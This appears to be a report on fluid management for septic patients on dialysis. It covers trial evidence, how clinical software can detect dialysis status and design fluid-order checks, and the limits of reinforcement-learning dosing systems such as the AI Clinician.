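Lung ultrasound helps with the second question. Fluid in the lung tissue appears as bright vertical streaks, which a trained clinician can look for at the bedside within minutes. Yaxley and colleagues report that, in small randomized trials, dialysis patients had better long-term control of weight and blood pressure when clinicians used lung ultrasound in their care. Those trials concerned routine dialysis, and nobody has established how best to use the method during septic shock. Pneumonia can produce similar streaks, which makes the scan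 harder to interpret in a patient who may have both.

Every dialysis patient also has a target weight, at which the dialysis team thinks she has the right amount of fluid. If she weighs three kilograms more than that, she is probably carrying about three extra liters. In sepsis, some of that fluid may have leaked into the tissues, so she can be above her target weight and still have too little fluid in her blood vessels. A weight well below the target supports giving fluid.

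A vasopressor works within minutes and wears off soon after staff stop the infusion. One risk is that if the blood vessels are nearly empty, narrowing them can raise the blood pressure reading while the organs still receive too little blood.

This is one reason why the Surviving Sepsis guidelines recommend giving fluid before vasopressors, though the evidence is of very low certainty. They allow clinicians to give both at once in unstable shock. Two small trials found that early norepinephrine reduced the amount of fluid patients needed and lowered short-term mortality, but CLOVERS did not find lower mortality in its participants as a whole. Prescott and colleagues list five more ongoing trials of vasopressor timing.

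The guidelines recommend norepinephrine over dopamine, based on evidence that SCCM rates as high certainty. Dopamine more often causes abnormal heart rhythms, and dialysis patients are already prone to these because their potassium levels swing between sessions. The physician in Henderson who chose dopamine avoided giving the large volume of fluid, but norepinephrine would have done the same with less risk to the heart.

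The guidelines suggest starting a vasopressor through an ordinary vein rather than waiting for a central line, although the drug can damage the surrounding tissue if it leaks. Across seven studies, about 6 percent of patients treated this way had a complication. Where possible, staff should avoid using a dialysis patient's fistula arm for the infusion or the blood pressure cuff. Yaxley and colleagues add that the right target pressure is uncertain for patients used to high blood pressure.

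Urgent dialysis treats the effects of too much fluid or a dangerous potassium level, not low blood pressure itself. It can make an early bolus safer if a team is ready to remove the fluid once the patient's circulation improves. But it is a poor reason to give fluid freely, because the patient may be too unstable for many hours to have the fluid removed.

Changing the type of fluid does not solve the volume problem. Albumin, a blood protein given in solution, should in theory stay in the vessels longer, so less would be needed. Eraky and colleagues report that trials in critically ill patients have not shown a clear advantage for albumin over crystalloids, and one of the largest, CRISTAL, excluded people on hemodialysis. SCCM suggests using crystalloids alone, and balanced solutions such as lactated Ringer's over normal saline. Some clinicians avoid lactated Ringer's in kidney failure because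 it contains potassium, but 2.1 liters contain only about 8 millimoles, less than a banana does. Large amounts of saline can make the blood more acidic, which drives potassium out of the cells and into the blood.

### How strong a contraindication?

Dialysis does not by itself rule out giving fluid for sepsis. Most of the retrospective studies found no clear harm from the full volume, one found harm from giving less, and even patients in the restrictive group of CLOVERS had received about two liters. A rule that dialysis patients with sepsis get no fluid would go against most of this evidence and deprive some patients of a treatment they need.

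The evidence supports treating dialysis as a relative contraindication to an automatic bolus of 30 mL/kg, one that runs to the end without anyone examining the patient along the way. Stopping to reassess takes a few minutes, whereas removing two liters from an unstable patient can take most of a day. That difference justifies caution even though nobody has proved that the full bolus causes more deaths. The case is stronger after the first two liters, because CLOVERS tested further boluses and the dialysis patients who received them died more often.

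Patients on dialysis also differ too much for one rule to suit them all. The case against a large bolus is strongest for a patient who makes no urine, has missed a session, already needs oxygen and has crackles in both lungs. No trial has tested the bolus in such patients, but the physiology is clear enough that a physician should normally start a vasopressor early, limit any fluid to small test doses, and call the dialysis team at once. The danger is greater if the patient has a known weak heart or the hospital cannot provide dialysis that night.

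The case against a large bolus is weakest for a patient who finished dialysis an hour ago below her target weight, has been vomiting for two days and has clear lungs. She may need the full 30 mL/kg, and a physician who withholds it only because she is on dialysis could harm her. Patients who still produce urine can also tolerate more fluid.

Some patients have normal blood pressure, and their only sign of poor circulation is a raised lactate. Prescott and colleagues advise clinicians to consider fluid when lactate is between 2 and 4, particularly if there are "no contraindications to fluid administration". When a dialysis patient is in this position, clinicians have time to examine her, repeat the lactate test and check her last dialysis record before giving fluid.

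## Building a contraindication check

A sepsis protocol can treat dialysis as a reason for caution only if the patient's dialysis status is known before anyone orders fluid. A contraindication check is a software step that establishes that status. The check itself takes a few lines of code, but finding the dialysis status is harder because a hospital record can store it in half a dozen places, and most of them may be empty for a given patient.

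### Where a record shows dialysis

| Place in the record | When it can help | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Problem list, the running summary of a patient's conditions | At once, if the hospital has treated the patient before | Nobody has kept it up to date |
| Diagnosis codes | At once for earlier visits, after discharge for this one | A code may be too general, or remain after a transplant |
| Procedure codes | After a past session at the same hospital | Sessions at an outside clinic leave no trace |
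| Nursing record of lines and devices | Once a nurse has examined the patient and charted what she found | A fistula is easier to overlook than a catheter |
| Dialysis orders | Often hours after arrival, when the kidney team plans a session | Too late for the first bolus |
| Clinicians' notes | At once for old notes, as staff write them for new ones | The software has to interpret free text |

A check that looks for kidney disease on the problem list could miss many dialysis patients. Bellin, Hellebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Epidemiology of nursing home dialysis patients*, studied the records of a company that provides dialysis inside nursing homes in eight American states. Every patient was on dialysis, but in 38 percent of 9,274 treatment episodes the problem list had no recognizable code for kidney disease. The list was empty in 25 percent of episodes, and 18 percent of the remaining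 lists had no such code. Hospital lists could be more complete, because staff at a dialysis company may see little need to record a condition all their patients share. But *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* cites a network whose problem lists were only 4.7 percent complete for renal insufficiency, a category that includes much milder disease.

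Problem lists become outdated partly because clinicians stop trusting them. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* followed an earlier study in which the same team observed and interviewed 63 clinicians, some of whom had given up updating the lists because they were so incomplete. In another trial, the team's software searched patients' medications, laboratory results and billing records for diagnoses missing from the lists, and suggested them to clinicians. Additions to the lists rose by 300 percent for the 17 conditions the software covered. Before any dialysis patients become septic, a hospital could use the same method to find those whose problem lists don't mention dialysis.

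American hospitals use the diagnosis code Z99.2 for dependence on dialysis and N18.6 for end-stage kidney disease. A check that accepted every code for chronic kidney disease would flag many people who have never had dialysis. Codes for fistula surgery are also misleading, because surgeons may create a fistula months before dialysis starts. *Developing and validating an algorithm to identify incident chronic dialysis patients*, an Italian study, therefore does not count an admission for end-stage kidney disease if the only dialysis-related procedure was creating dialysis access.

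Nurses' records of lines and devices can identify a patient who gets dialysis elsewhere. In the nursing-home study, 54 percent of patients had a tunneled catheter in the neck on first admission. Another 44 percent had a fistula or graft in the arm (a graft is an artificial tube that joins an artery to a vein). A check that looked only for catheters would miss this second group, which probably makes up a larger share of dialysis patients who live at home.

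A current dialysis order, when there is one, is strong evidence that a patient is on dialysis. Imaizumi, Yokota and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an algorithm for identifying patients undergoing dialysis*, found that all 88 patients with a prescription for peritoneal dialysis fluid at six Japanese university hospitals were on dialysis. But most of the hospitals' hemodialysis patients had their sessions at neighboring clinics.

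Searching clinical notes can identify dialysis patients whom coded data miss. *Combining structured and unstructured data to identify a cohort of ICU patients* (2014) searched the records of 24,506 adults in intensive care for signs of dialysis and found 1,844 possible cases. Of these, 363 appeared only in the notes and 220 only in the coded data, which included nurses' coded observations. A manual review estimated that 78 percent of the possible cases had received dialysis and that the combined search had missed none, though the confidence interval allowed for missing up to 14 percent. The search covered records of whole hospital stays, which contain far more information than is available in the first ten minutes.

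### How accurate the codes are

The largest test comes from England, where kidney centers report every patient on long-term treatment to a national registry. *Identification of patients undergoing chronic kidney replacement therapy in primary and secondary care data* (Santhakumaran, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) compared that registry with the medical records of about 19 million people. Family doctors' codes identified 77 percent of the registry's dialysis patients, and hospital codes 84 percent.

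The codes also identified many people who were not on long-term dialysis. According to the registry, only 54 percent of people with a family doctor's dialysis code and 49 percent of those with a hospital code were dialysis patients at the time. Some of the others had probably needed dialysis for a short illness and recovered. About 1,700 of the people identified through family doctors' codes had received a transplant.

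For dialysis and transplants together, accepting a code from either source raised sensitivity to 99 percent, but only 59 percent of the people identified were in the registry. Requiring a code from both sources raised that share to 93 percent but lowered sensitivity to 84 percent. The looser rule still wrongly flagged only about 16,000 of 19 million people, a specificity of 99.9 percent. Its share of correct flags should be higher among hospital patients with sepsis alerts, because dialysis is much more common among them.

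A sepsis check should use the looser rule for identifying dialysis patients, because a patient it misses may receive two liters of fluid, whereas a false match only requires the physician to fill in a volume or correct the record.

Stricter definitions can miss a large share of patients. *Validation of a case definition to define chronic dialysis using outpatient administrative data* tested billing claims in Alberta, Canada, against a registry of 2,227 dialysis patients. A definition that required two claims at least 90 days apart identified 1,657 people, and one that required continuous claims identified 1,508. Even if all 1,508 were correct, the second definition would have found only 68 percent of the patients in the registry. Missing that many patients may be acceptable in research that aims to exclude short-term dialysis, but not in a check meant to protect patients from fluid.

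Blood tests can identify some patients whom diagnosis codes miss. In *Ascertainment and Verification of End-Stage Renal Disease and End-Stage Liver Disease*, a study of people with HIV, diagnosis codes identified 27 percent of 62 verified cases of end-stage kidney disease, and laboratory criteria identified 77 percent. Using both identified all 62 cases, with a specificity of 99 percent.

A high creatinine does not show that a patient is on dialysis. Imaizumi and colleagues studied 1,142 people with an estimated filtration rate below 15, and 56 percent of them were on dialysis. This rate is a measure of kidney function calculated from creatinine, and it is around 100 in a healthy young adult. A formula using seven laboratory values separated the two groups well, and when it classified someone as a dialysis patient, it was right 91 to 96 percent of the time. It could do much worse in an emergency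 department, because most of the people studied were outpatients whose kidney function doctors had followed for two years. The formula also uses albumin, which falls in sepsis, and the gap between sodium and chloride, which a saline infusion narrows.

A result close to normal is more informative, because dialysis patients rarely have one. At one of the Japanese hospitals, 114 of 117 dialysis patients had a filtration rate below 15. Frail patients can be exceptions because people with little muscle produce little creatinine. In the nursing-home study, about a fifth of the episodes began with a creatinine below 3.7 mg/dL, and about one in 100 with 1.7 or lower. A patient who has just had dialysis may also have a misleadingly low creatinine. A hospital that uses blood tests to rule out dialysis should therefore require a filtration rate well above 15.

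### A new arrival by ambulance

All these gaps can coincide when an ambulance brings in someone the hospital has never treated. The hospital has no problem list, codes or old notes for her, and her dialysis clinic keeps separate records. Nobody has charted a catheter yet, and dialysis won't be ordered for hours. The first creatinine result may take an hour, and a high value could come from long-standing kidney failure or from new damage caused by sepsis. A patient the hospital has treated for years can also start with an empty chart if staff don't yet know her name.

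People who have just started dialysis are almost as hard to identify. In the English study, only half of those who began dialysis in 2020 had a relevant code in their family doctor's records within three months of starting.

The patient may be too confused to say whether she is on dialysis. The ambulance crew or a relative may know, and a nursing home normally sends papers with its residents. Otherwise a nurse has to look at the patient's chest and feel her arms, which takes less than a minute. Hart found the Henderson patient's catheter this way.

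Records from other hospitals can help if the software retrieves them in time. Dialysis patients in nursing homes are hospitalized often, and 62 percent of the treatment episodes in Bellin and colleagues' study ended in a hospital admission. These patients' dialysis is usually on record somewhere, though perhaps not at the hospital treating them now.

### Dialysis recorded, excluded or unknown

A check that allows for missing information needs three outcomes. In outline, it could work like this:

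```
when a sepsis alert fires:
    send the alert, whatever the dialysis status

when a prescriber opens the fluid order:
    if a clinician has answered the dialysis question on this visit:
        status = RECORDED if the answer was yes, EXCLUDED if no
    else if the record shows current dialysis and nothing contradicts it:
        status = RECORDED
    else if a blood test from this visit makes dialysis very unlikely:
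        status = EXCLUDED
    else:
        status = UNKNOWN

    RECORDED: leave the volume blank; show last session and target weight
    EXCLUDED: fill in the usual 30 mL/kg
    UNKNOWN:  ask "Is this patient on dialysis?" and leave the volume blank
```

A simpler check would leave the volume blank if the record shows dialysis and fill in 30 mL/kg otherwise. A programmer could write this without deciding how to handle an empty record. Because an empty record doesn't show dialysis, the form would default to the full volume, just as it would for a patient whose kidneys are known to be healthy.

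If 50 of 1,000 patients with sepsis alerts are on dialysis, a check with 90 percent sensitivity would miss five of them. With the 84 percent sensitivity of English hospital codes, it would miss eight, and with family doctors' codes, about 12. If it relied on problem lists like those in the nursing homes, it would miss 19. Some of the missed patients would not receive a large bolus, because their blood pressure was normal or because a nurse or physician noticed the dialysis.

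The average sensitivity can hide which patients the check misses. Perhaps 40 of the 50 patients are regulars, and the software recognizes all of them, but it recognizes only five of the ten who are new to the hospital. Its sensitivity is then 90 percent overall but 50 percent for new patients.

An empty field is also stronger evidence against dialysis when the patient has a long record. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients with long records are on dialysis, and the check finds 45 of them and flags no one else. Of the 955 patients it doesn't flag, five are on dialysis, so the chance for each falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. For a patient with no record, the chance is still 5 percent. The two-outcome check treats both kinds of patient as not on dialysis.

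With three outcomes, the five missed patients go into the unknown group, where a clinician can still identify them. But clinicians will also see the question for many other patients. If blood tests exclude dialysis in 800 of the 1,000 patients and the record identifies 45, the question appears for the remaining 155, or 31 times for each dialysis patient missing from the record. This ratio would be higher in the first half hour of a visit, before the blood results are back. Answering takes a few seconds, so this seems acceptable, but only if the form shows the question once per visit and saves the answer.

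### Four ways to respond

Once the software has the patient's dialysis status, a hospital could silence the alert, keep it but remove the default fluid volume, ask the clinician a question, or block the order.

Silencing the alert for dialysis patients is easy to program and would do the most damage. In the example above, it would affect the 45 dialysis patients whom the record identifies. If 18 percent of alerts in dialysis patients are correct, a low figure that allows for many false alarms from creatinine, eight of the 45 have sepsis. If 42 percent are correct, 19 do. Clinicians would get no alert for any of these cases, although dialysis patients develop sepsis unusually often and frequently die of it. The five dialysis patients whom the record misses would still trigger alerts, and their order forms would still offer the full fluid volume.

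Removing the default fluid dose keeps the infection warning but leaves treatment as a separate decision. Prescribers often accept what a form fills in for them. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* (Sonoda, 2025), a review of software for patients with weak kidneys, describes a system that automatically entered a dose suited to the patient's kidney function. Prescribers accepted 96 percent of its 44,267 recommended orders. This habit is very useful when the suggested dose is right, but it can harm a patient who makes no urine if the form suggests 30 mL/kg of fluid.

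A hurried physician can type 2,100 milliliters into a blank field from habit, so leaving the field blank does not guarantee a better decision. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to stop unhelpful practices in primary care, found favorable results in only five of 13 studies of order sets and preference lists. Alerts did about as well, with favorable results in 12 of 28.

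Some order forms already include a question about the fluid dose. At Salem Health, a hospital group in Oregon, a prescriber who does not plan to give 30 mL/kg selects a contraindication from a list, then chooses a set volume or a different weight-based dose. Schneider (2024) introduced the form to staff in *Easier way to order sepsis-related fluids*. Houston Methodist's *Sepsis Order Sets Updated* describes a similar change. For patients without obesity, the prescriber states whether the dose is 30 mL/kg and, if it isn't, selects a reason. The notice presents this as a way to meet the Medicare documentation rule.

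These forms make it easier to order less fluid, but prescribers give a reason only after they have decided against the full dose. A physician who doesn't know that the patient is on dialysis enters the full 30 mL/kg and sees no further questions. To catch that mistake, the dialysis question has to come before the dose question, and it has to appear whenever the patient's dialysis status is unknown.

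The question should also allow the answer "can't tell yet". Without that option, a physician who needs to start treatment will probably click "no", and the record will wrongly show that a contraindication was ruled out. If the physician selects "can't tell yet", the form can offer a first bolus of 250 or 500 milliliters while someone examines the patient.

The strongest response is to block the order. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes a soft stop as a message that the user usually only has to acknowledge before continuing. A hard stop prevents the order, or allows it only after a significant step such as a call to a pharmacist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" more broadly, for any prompt that the prescriber must respond to before continuing, which would include a compulsory question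 about dialysis. The difference matters at the bedside because a prescriber can answer a question in seconds, but reaching a specialist at night can take half an hour.

### The Philadelphia trial of a near-hard stop

Two Philadelphia hospitals tested the stricter kind of block in a randomized trial that began in August 2006. Strom and Schinnar (2011) summarize the results in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin.

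The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. If someone in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient who was already on the other, a window displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The prescriber could get past the warning by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Pharmacists telephoned prescribers in the second group about the interaction, as they had before the trial.

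The block made prescribers less likely to reorder the drug. After 57 percent of 194 alerts, they did not reorder it within ten minutes. In the control group, the same was true for 13.5 percent of the 148 occasions when an alert would have fired. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board had questioned whether it was right to withhold an alert that seemed obviously useful from the control group. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers check for unintended effects every month. They found four. One patient received the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin one and three days late. The board decided these effects were serious enough to end the trial early.

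A review of the four patients' records found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, reported that none of them came to harm. But the trial does show that a safety block can keep patients from a treatment they need, which could injure them. The alerts in the first group involved 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay or omission of this kind. Strom and Schinnar point out that nobody counted how many bleeds the block prevented, so its overall effect on patients is unknown.

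A day without warfarin is often harmless, but a patient in septic shock with a blood pressure of 70 can deteriorate within minutes. Since dialysis is only a relative contraindication, a rule that blocks all fluid until a kidney specialist approves it would sometimes be wrong as well as slow. If a hospital wants a block, it should apply only to the full volume. The first 250 or 500 milliliters, the antibiotics and any vasopressor should go through without approval.

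### What alerts for weak kidneys have achieved

Hospitals have far more experience with alerts about drugs that are unsafe in kidney failure than with alerts about fluid. Sonoda describes three comparisons in which software recommended doses to prescribers. The largest covered 7,490 hospital patients with reduced kidney function. In that comparison, the share of orders with an appropriate dose rose from 54 to 67 percent, and the share with an appropriate frequency from 35 to 59 percent. Only 15 percent of the 97,151 alerts led to a change in the order.

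In a study set in an emergency department, which is closer to the situation in sepsis, physicians who saw the alerts reduced the dose appropriately in 58 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for those who did not. In a third study, covering clinics and hospital wards, the figures were 56 and 21 percent. These are large improvements, but even with the alerts, at least four in ten patients got a dose too high for their kidneys.

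Many alerts have no effect because prescribers dismiss them. In an outpatient study of drugs that can damage the kidneys, prescribers ignored 78 percent of 4,120 alerts. Reviewers assessed 289 of those decisions and judged 71 percent inappropriate. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that only alerts that interrupt the prescriber have support from randomized trials, so making alerts less intrusive is not an evidence-based solution.

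Sending the alert to a pharmacist seems to work better. At Sonoda's hospital, prescriptions for four drugs came with a printed sheet of doses adjusted for kidney function, and the pharmacist checked it before dispensing. Dosing errors fell from 26 to 3 percent. The reviewer carried out this before-and-after comparison himself, so it needs confirmation elsewhere. The pharmacist check may also be hard to copy for sepsis, because emergency departments keep saline on a shelf and a nurse can hang a bag before a pharmacist sees the order.

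Alerts that improve prescribing do not always improve outcomes. *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts* (Quickfall, La and Koyner, 2024) describes a program for children that warned clinicians when a patient was on several drugs that can harm the kidneys. Exposure to the drugs fell by 38 percent and acute kidney injury by 64 percent. When nine children's hospitals adopted the method, kidney injury fell by 23 percent. A similar program for adults also reduced exposure to the drugs, but had no significant effect on the worsening of kidney injury, the need for dialysis or deaths. But in an older hospital study of adults, cited in *Renally Inappropriate Medications in the Old Population*, alerts about rising creatinine reduced the risk of severe kidney impairment by 55 percent.

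A fluid check is likely to benefit less from this approach than a drug check. For many drugs, the software can fill in the right dose from a table of doses by kidney function, but no such table exists for fluid in a septic dialysis patient. The software can only remove a poor default and show the physician the information she needs to choose a volume. Quickfall and colleagues likewise advise using risk scores and alerts together with the whole clinical picture, especially in decisions about fluids.

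### Testing before and after launch

Before using the check on real patients, a hospital can test most of its logic on fictitious ones in a copy of the record system. Each fictitious patient should represent one situation that the check could get wrong.

| Simulated patient | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Regular hemodialysis patient with a current dialysis code | Recorded: alert sent, volume left blank |
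| New arrival by ambulance with no record | Unknown: question appears |
| Peritoneal dialysis patient whose only sign is an order for dialysis fluid | Recorded |
| Transplant two years ago, old dialysis code still on file, no blood results yet | Unknown, because the entries conflict |
| Fistula in place, dialysis not yet started, creatinine of 6 | Unknown: question appears |
| Two weeks of dialysis after surgery last year, normal creatinine today | Excluded: usual default |
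| Dialysis patient who has been vomiting and is below target weight | Recorded, but the prescriber can still order 30 mL/kg |

A check with only two outcomes fails the second patient. The last patient tests whether the safeguard has turned into a ban. The sepsis alert must still go out in every case.

Testing with simulated patients shows whether the rules work as written, but not whether real records contain the data the rules need. To find out, the hospital can run the check silently, with the software classifying real patients and storing the results without displaying them. Reviewers then compare the results with the patients' charts and the dialysis unit's patient list. They have to include a sample from the excluded group, because a dialysis patient whom the software wrongly excluded will appear only there. They should also record how much of the chart existed when the order form opened,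 because the check can't use a code that someone adds later.

If 1,000 alerts include 50 dialysis patients and the check finds 45, its estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 percent. A small hospital may need to run the check silently for a year or more to collect 50 such patients. A silent run also can't show whether clinicians will answer the question truthfully, since they never see it. To find out, a hospital could start with one department and have someone compare the answers with the charts every week.

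After launch, reviewers should look at every dialysis patient who received more than a liter of fluid and every patient whose "no" turned out to be wrong. They should look just as carefully for septic dialysis patients whose fluid, antibiotics or vasopressor came late, because a check designed to prevent overload can cause that delay. The Philadelphia researchers found their four cases because the ethics board required them to look. Many hospitals have no such information about their alerts. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* reports how effective hospital staff in Australia thought their medication alerts were. Of the 17 who answered, two were positive, eight negative and seven neutral, and none offered evidence for their opinion.

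Tests also go out of date. Quickfall and colleagues warn that record-system upgrades, data entry errors and changes in care can affect a score's accuracy, and they recommend validating every alert locally. In the Japanese study, 51 percent of dialysis patients in the four hospitals where Imaizumi and colleagues developed their formula had the diagnosis code N18.0, which was officially no longer valid. In the two hospitals where they tested the formula, one of 214 dialysis patients had it. A check built around that code would have found about half the dialysis patients in the first group and almost none in the second, without an error message. The hospital should therefore rerun the simulated patients after every upgrade or change of codes, and have staff compare the number of dialysis patients the check finds each month with the number the dialysis unit treats.

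## Systems that learn treatment doses from past patients

A contraindication check can alert a physician that a patient is on dialysis, but the physician still has to choose the volume of fluid. Researchers have built software that suggests the volume, based on how earlier patients were treated and whether they survived. The main guidelines give no separate dose for dialysis patients, so a system that could learn one would be useful, but the best-known systems learn from very little information about patients' kidneys.

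### From a risk score to a dose

A machine-learning alert estimates how likely a patient is to have sepsis, and a hospital can later compare the estimate with the diagnosis. A suggested dose is harder to check. If a patient received 500 milliliters of fluid and survived, her record does not show what would have happened if she had received 2,100. Each dose also changes her condition before the next one, and a dose may cause her death weeks later.

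Reinforcement learning is a way of choosing a series of actions. An Emory University article on its use in sepsis compares it to a program learning chess, which observes the board, makes a move, and then faces a new position. A chess program can lose a million games while it learns, but nobody can let software experiment on septic patients, so the medical versions learn from treatments that clinicians have already given.

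### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known example, the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. They describe the method in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). A seminar on reinforcement learning hosts the full text as *AI Clinician optimal treatment*.

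The team divided up to 72 hours of data on each patient into four-hour steps. Within each step, they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up amounts such as urine output. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients, called "states". The system treats all patients in a state as interchangeable.

For each four-hour step, the AI Clinician chooses one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 combinations. The fluid levels are none, up to 50 milliliters, 50 to 180, 180 to 530, and more than 530. Because the top level has no upper limit, 600 milliliters and the standard 2,100 count as the same action. The system therefore could not have learned whether a dialysis patient does better with a moderate bolus or a full one. When it recommends a level, it suggests the median dose that patients at that level received.

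A patient's treatment earns 100 points if she is alive after 90 days and loses 100 if she is not. The value of a state is the number of points that a patient in it can expect:

V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Σₛ′ T(s′,s,a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the patient's current state and a is a combination of doses. The policy π gives the probability of choosing each combination in that state. T is the probability that the patient then moves to state s′. The team estimated it by counting how often this move happened in the Boston records. R is the reward for arriving in s′, and it is zero until the patient's record ends. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The team set it at 0.99, so survival 14 steps away still counts for about 87 of its 100 points.

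The value of a state is the average value of the outcomes that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is. The software starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state. It then assigns each state the doses with the highest expected value, recalculates, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

The team estimated the value of the resulting policy at 84.5 on the test data, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' own treatment. Patients whose doses matched the software's suggestions had the lowest mortality. But physicians' doses may match the suggestions more often in straightforward cases, which would produce the same pattern even if following the suggestions had no effect on survival.

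### Was dialysis among the variables?

The AI Clinician used 48 variables, which the article describes as demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values, fluids and vasopressors received, and fluid balance. The article does not mention dialysis status among them. Dialysis appears only in the description of the patients, 8.7 percent of whom had some form of it during the data collection. That figure probably includes many people whose kidneys had failed only temporarily.

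The model received a patient's earlier illnesses as an Elixhauser score, a standard summary of chronic conditions. Such a score reveals little about the kidneys. *preprocess.py*, a Microsoft script adapted from the AI Clinician's published code, adds one point for each condition a patient has from a list of 30. One of these is "renal failure", which includes diagnosis codes for chronic kidney disease, dialysis and kidney transplants. A dialysis patient with high blood pressure and a patient with obesity and depression therefore both score two points.

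The system's data included kidney function tests and urine output, which gave it indirect information about whether a patient was on dialysis. But these measurements look much the same in a dialysis patient and in someone whose kidneys have just failed from septic shock, though the second patient may recover and excrete the fluid within days. Komorowski and colleagues report that their states reflected patients' diagnoses "to some extent", so the clustering may have separated some of these patients.

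Later research has not consistently filled this gap. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a test environment for such systems, lists urine output as the variable that tracks kidney function over time in sepsis. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) goes further and includes dialysis among the treatments its system can switch on or off, but "off" does not distinguish a patient with healthy kidneys from a dialysis patient between sessions.

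The AI Clinician article gives no separate results for dialysis patients, so the risk that such a system could give them too much fluid is inferred from its design rather than observed. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, which would suit many dialysis patients. But that average covers all patients and does not show what the system recommended for those on dialysis.

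### How the dose could go wrong

Suppose a state contains 90 patients with working kidneys and 10 on dialysis, and that large and small doses of fluid lead to the survival rates below. The numbers are invented, and the values don't include a discount for time.

| Patients | Large dose: survival (value) | Small dose: survival (value) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 with working kidneys | 85% (70) | 80% (60) |
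| 10 on dialysis | 60% (20) | 75% (50) |
| All 100, as the software sees them | 82.5% (65) | 79.5% (59) |

The software recommends the large dose for everyone in the state because that dose has the higher average value. It is by far the worse choice for the dialysis patients. Adding another million patients with the same mixture would not help, because the averages would stay the same. The software would need a variable that separates the two groups.

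Physicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose can also mislead the software. Suppose that the dose makes no difference, that one in ten patients is on dialysis, and that 60 percent of dialysis patients survive, compared with 85 percent of patients with working kidneys. If physicians give the small dose to nine in ten dialysis patients but only half of the others, survival will be about 81 percent after small doses and 84 percent after large ones. The software's estimates would wrongly suggest that large doses improve survival, because physicians gave small doses more often to the patients most likely to die.

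The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* warns that factors missing from the record, such as a clinician's overall impression of a patient, can bias recommendations in this way. It advises treating most output from these systems as hypotheses. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) used 47 features and likewise notes that factors it left out could distort its results.

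The AI Clinician also had little data on dialysis patients in each of its states. It learned from 13,666 admissions with an average of about 14 steps each, or roughly 197,000 steps. Divided evenly, that is about 260 steps per state and ten for each combination of doses in a state. Yaxley and colleagues estimate that long-term dialysis patients make up 5 percent of intensive care admissions. If 5 percent of the steps also came from these patients, each state would have 13 of their steps to cover 25 dose combinations. The clustering would actually put more of these steps in some states than in others.

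Scarce data can lead a system to recommend too little fluid as well as too much. In the sepsis data used in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), the most common combination of doses made up 27.1 percent of the steps and the least common 1.9 percent. The article warns that existing methods may therefore recommend treatment that is not intensive enough. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) found that the patients who received the most fluid were fewer and more varied, which makes the effects of high doses hard to learn.

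The way the team selected patients could also push the advice towards less fluid. Komorowski and colleagues assumed that every patient had a SOFA score of zero before the illness, so their data may include dialysis patients who had an infection but no new organ damage. Such patients may do well with very little fluid, which would make small doses look better than they are for a dialysis patient in septic shock.

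### A timing error in most published studies

Dividing time into steps creates a further problem, which affects all patients. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) describes an error that many studies make when matching a patient's condition with her treatment. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80 percent of the papers the team examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment contained the error, including its own earlier work.

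Clinicians choose treatment at the start of a four-hour step or partway through it, but software can only summarize the step once it is over. Many studies make the error of pairing that summary with the treatment from the same step, as if the physician had seen all four hours of data before acting.

A dialysis patient might arrive in intensive care at 8:00 with low blood pressure and clear lungs, receive a liter of fluid at 8:30, and be breathing fast by 11:00 because some of the fluid has reached her lungs. The summary for 8:00 to 12:00 includes the fast breathing. The software pairs that summary with the liter of fluid, so the breathing looks like the reason for the treatment when it was a result. It may learn that physicians give a liter to patients who are already breathless.

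In the team's simulations, systems with this error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. After the researchers corrected the timing, simulated mortality fell by 8 to 10 percent.

Shifting the treatments by one step corrects the error, pairing the summary of 8:00 to 12:00 with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00. The software then learns from what clinicians could have known when they decided.

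Emory says the simulations were based on real clinical data but does not explain how the team built them. The mortality figure depends on the simulations' assumptions about how patients would respond to doses they never received. Emory also does not say whether the 8 to 10 percent is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points, or how often the error led to too much fluid rather than too little. The finding about the error is more secure than the estimate of lives saved, because the mismatch follows from how the studies arranged their data.

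Emory's account does not make clear whether the AI Clinician was among the affected studies. Komorowski and colleagues checked for a related problem. Their records showed when staff took a blood sample rather than when the result came back, so the software had some results before the physicians did. Delaying the results of the slower tests by four hours barely changed the estimated value of the system's policy. But that check did not address treatments given partway through a step.

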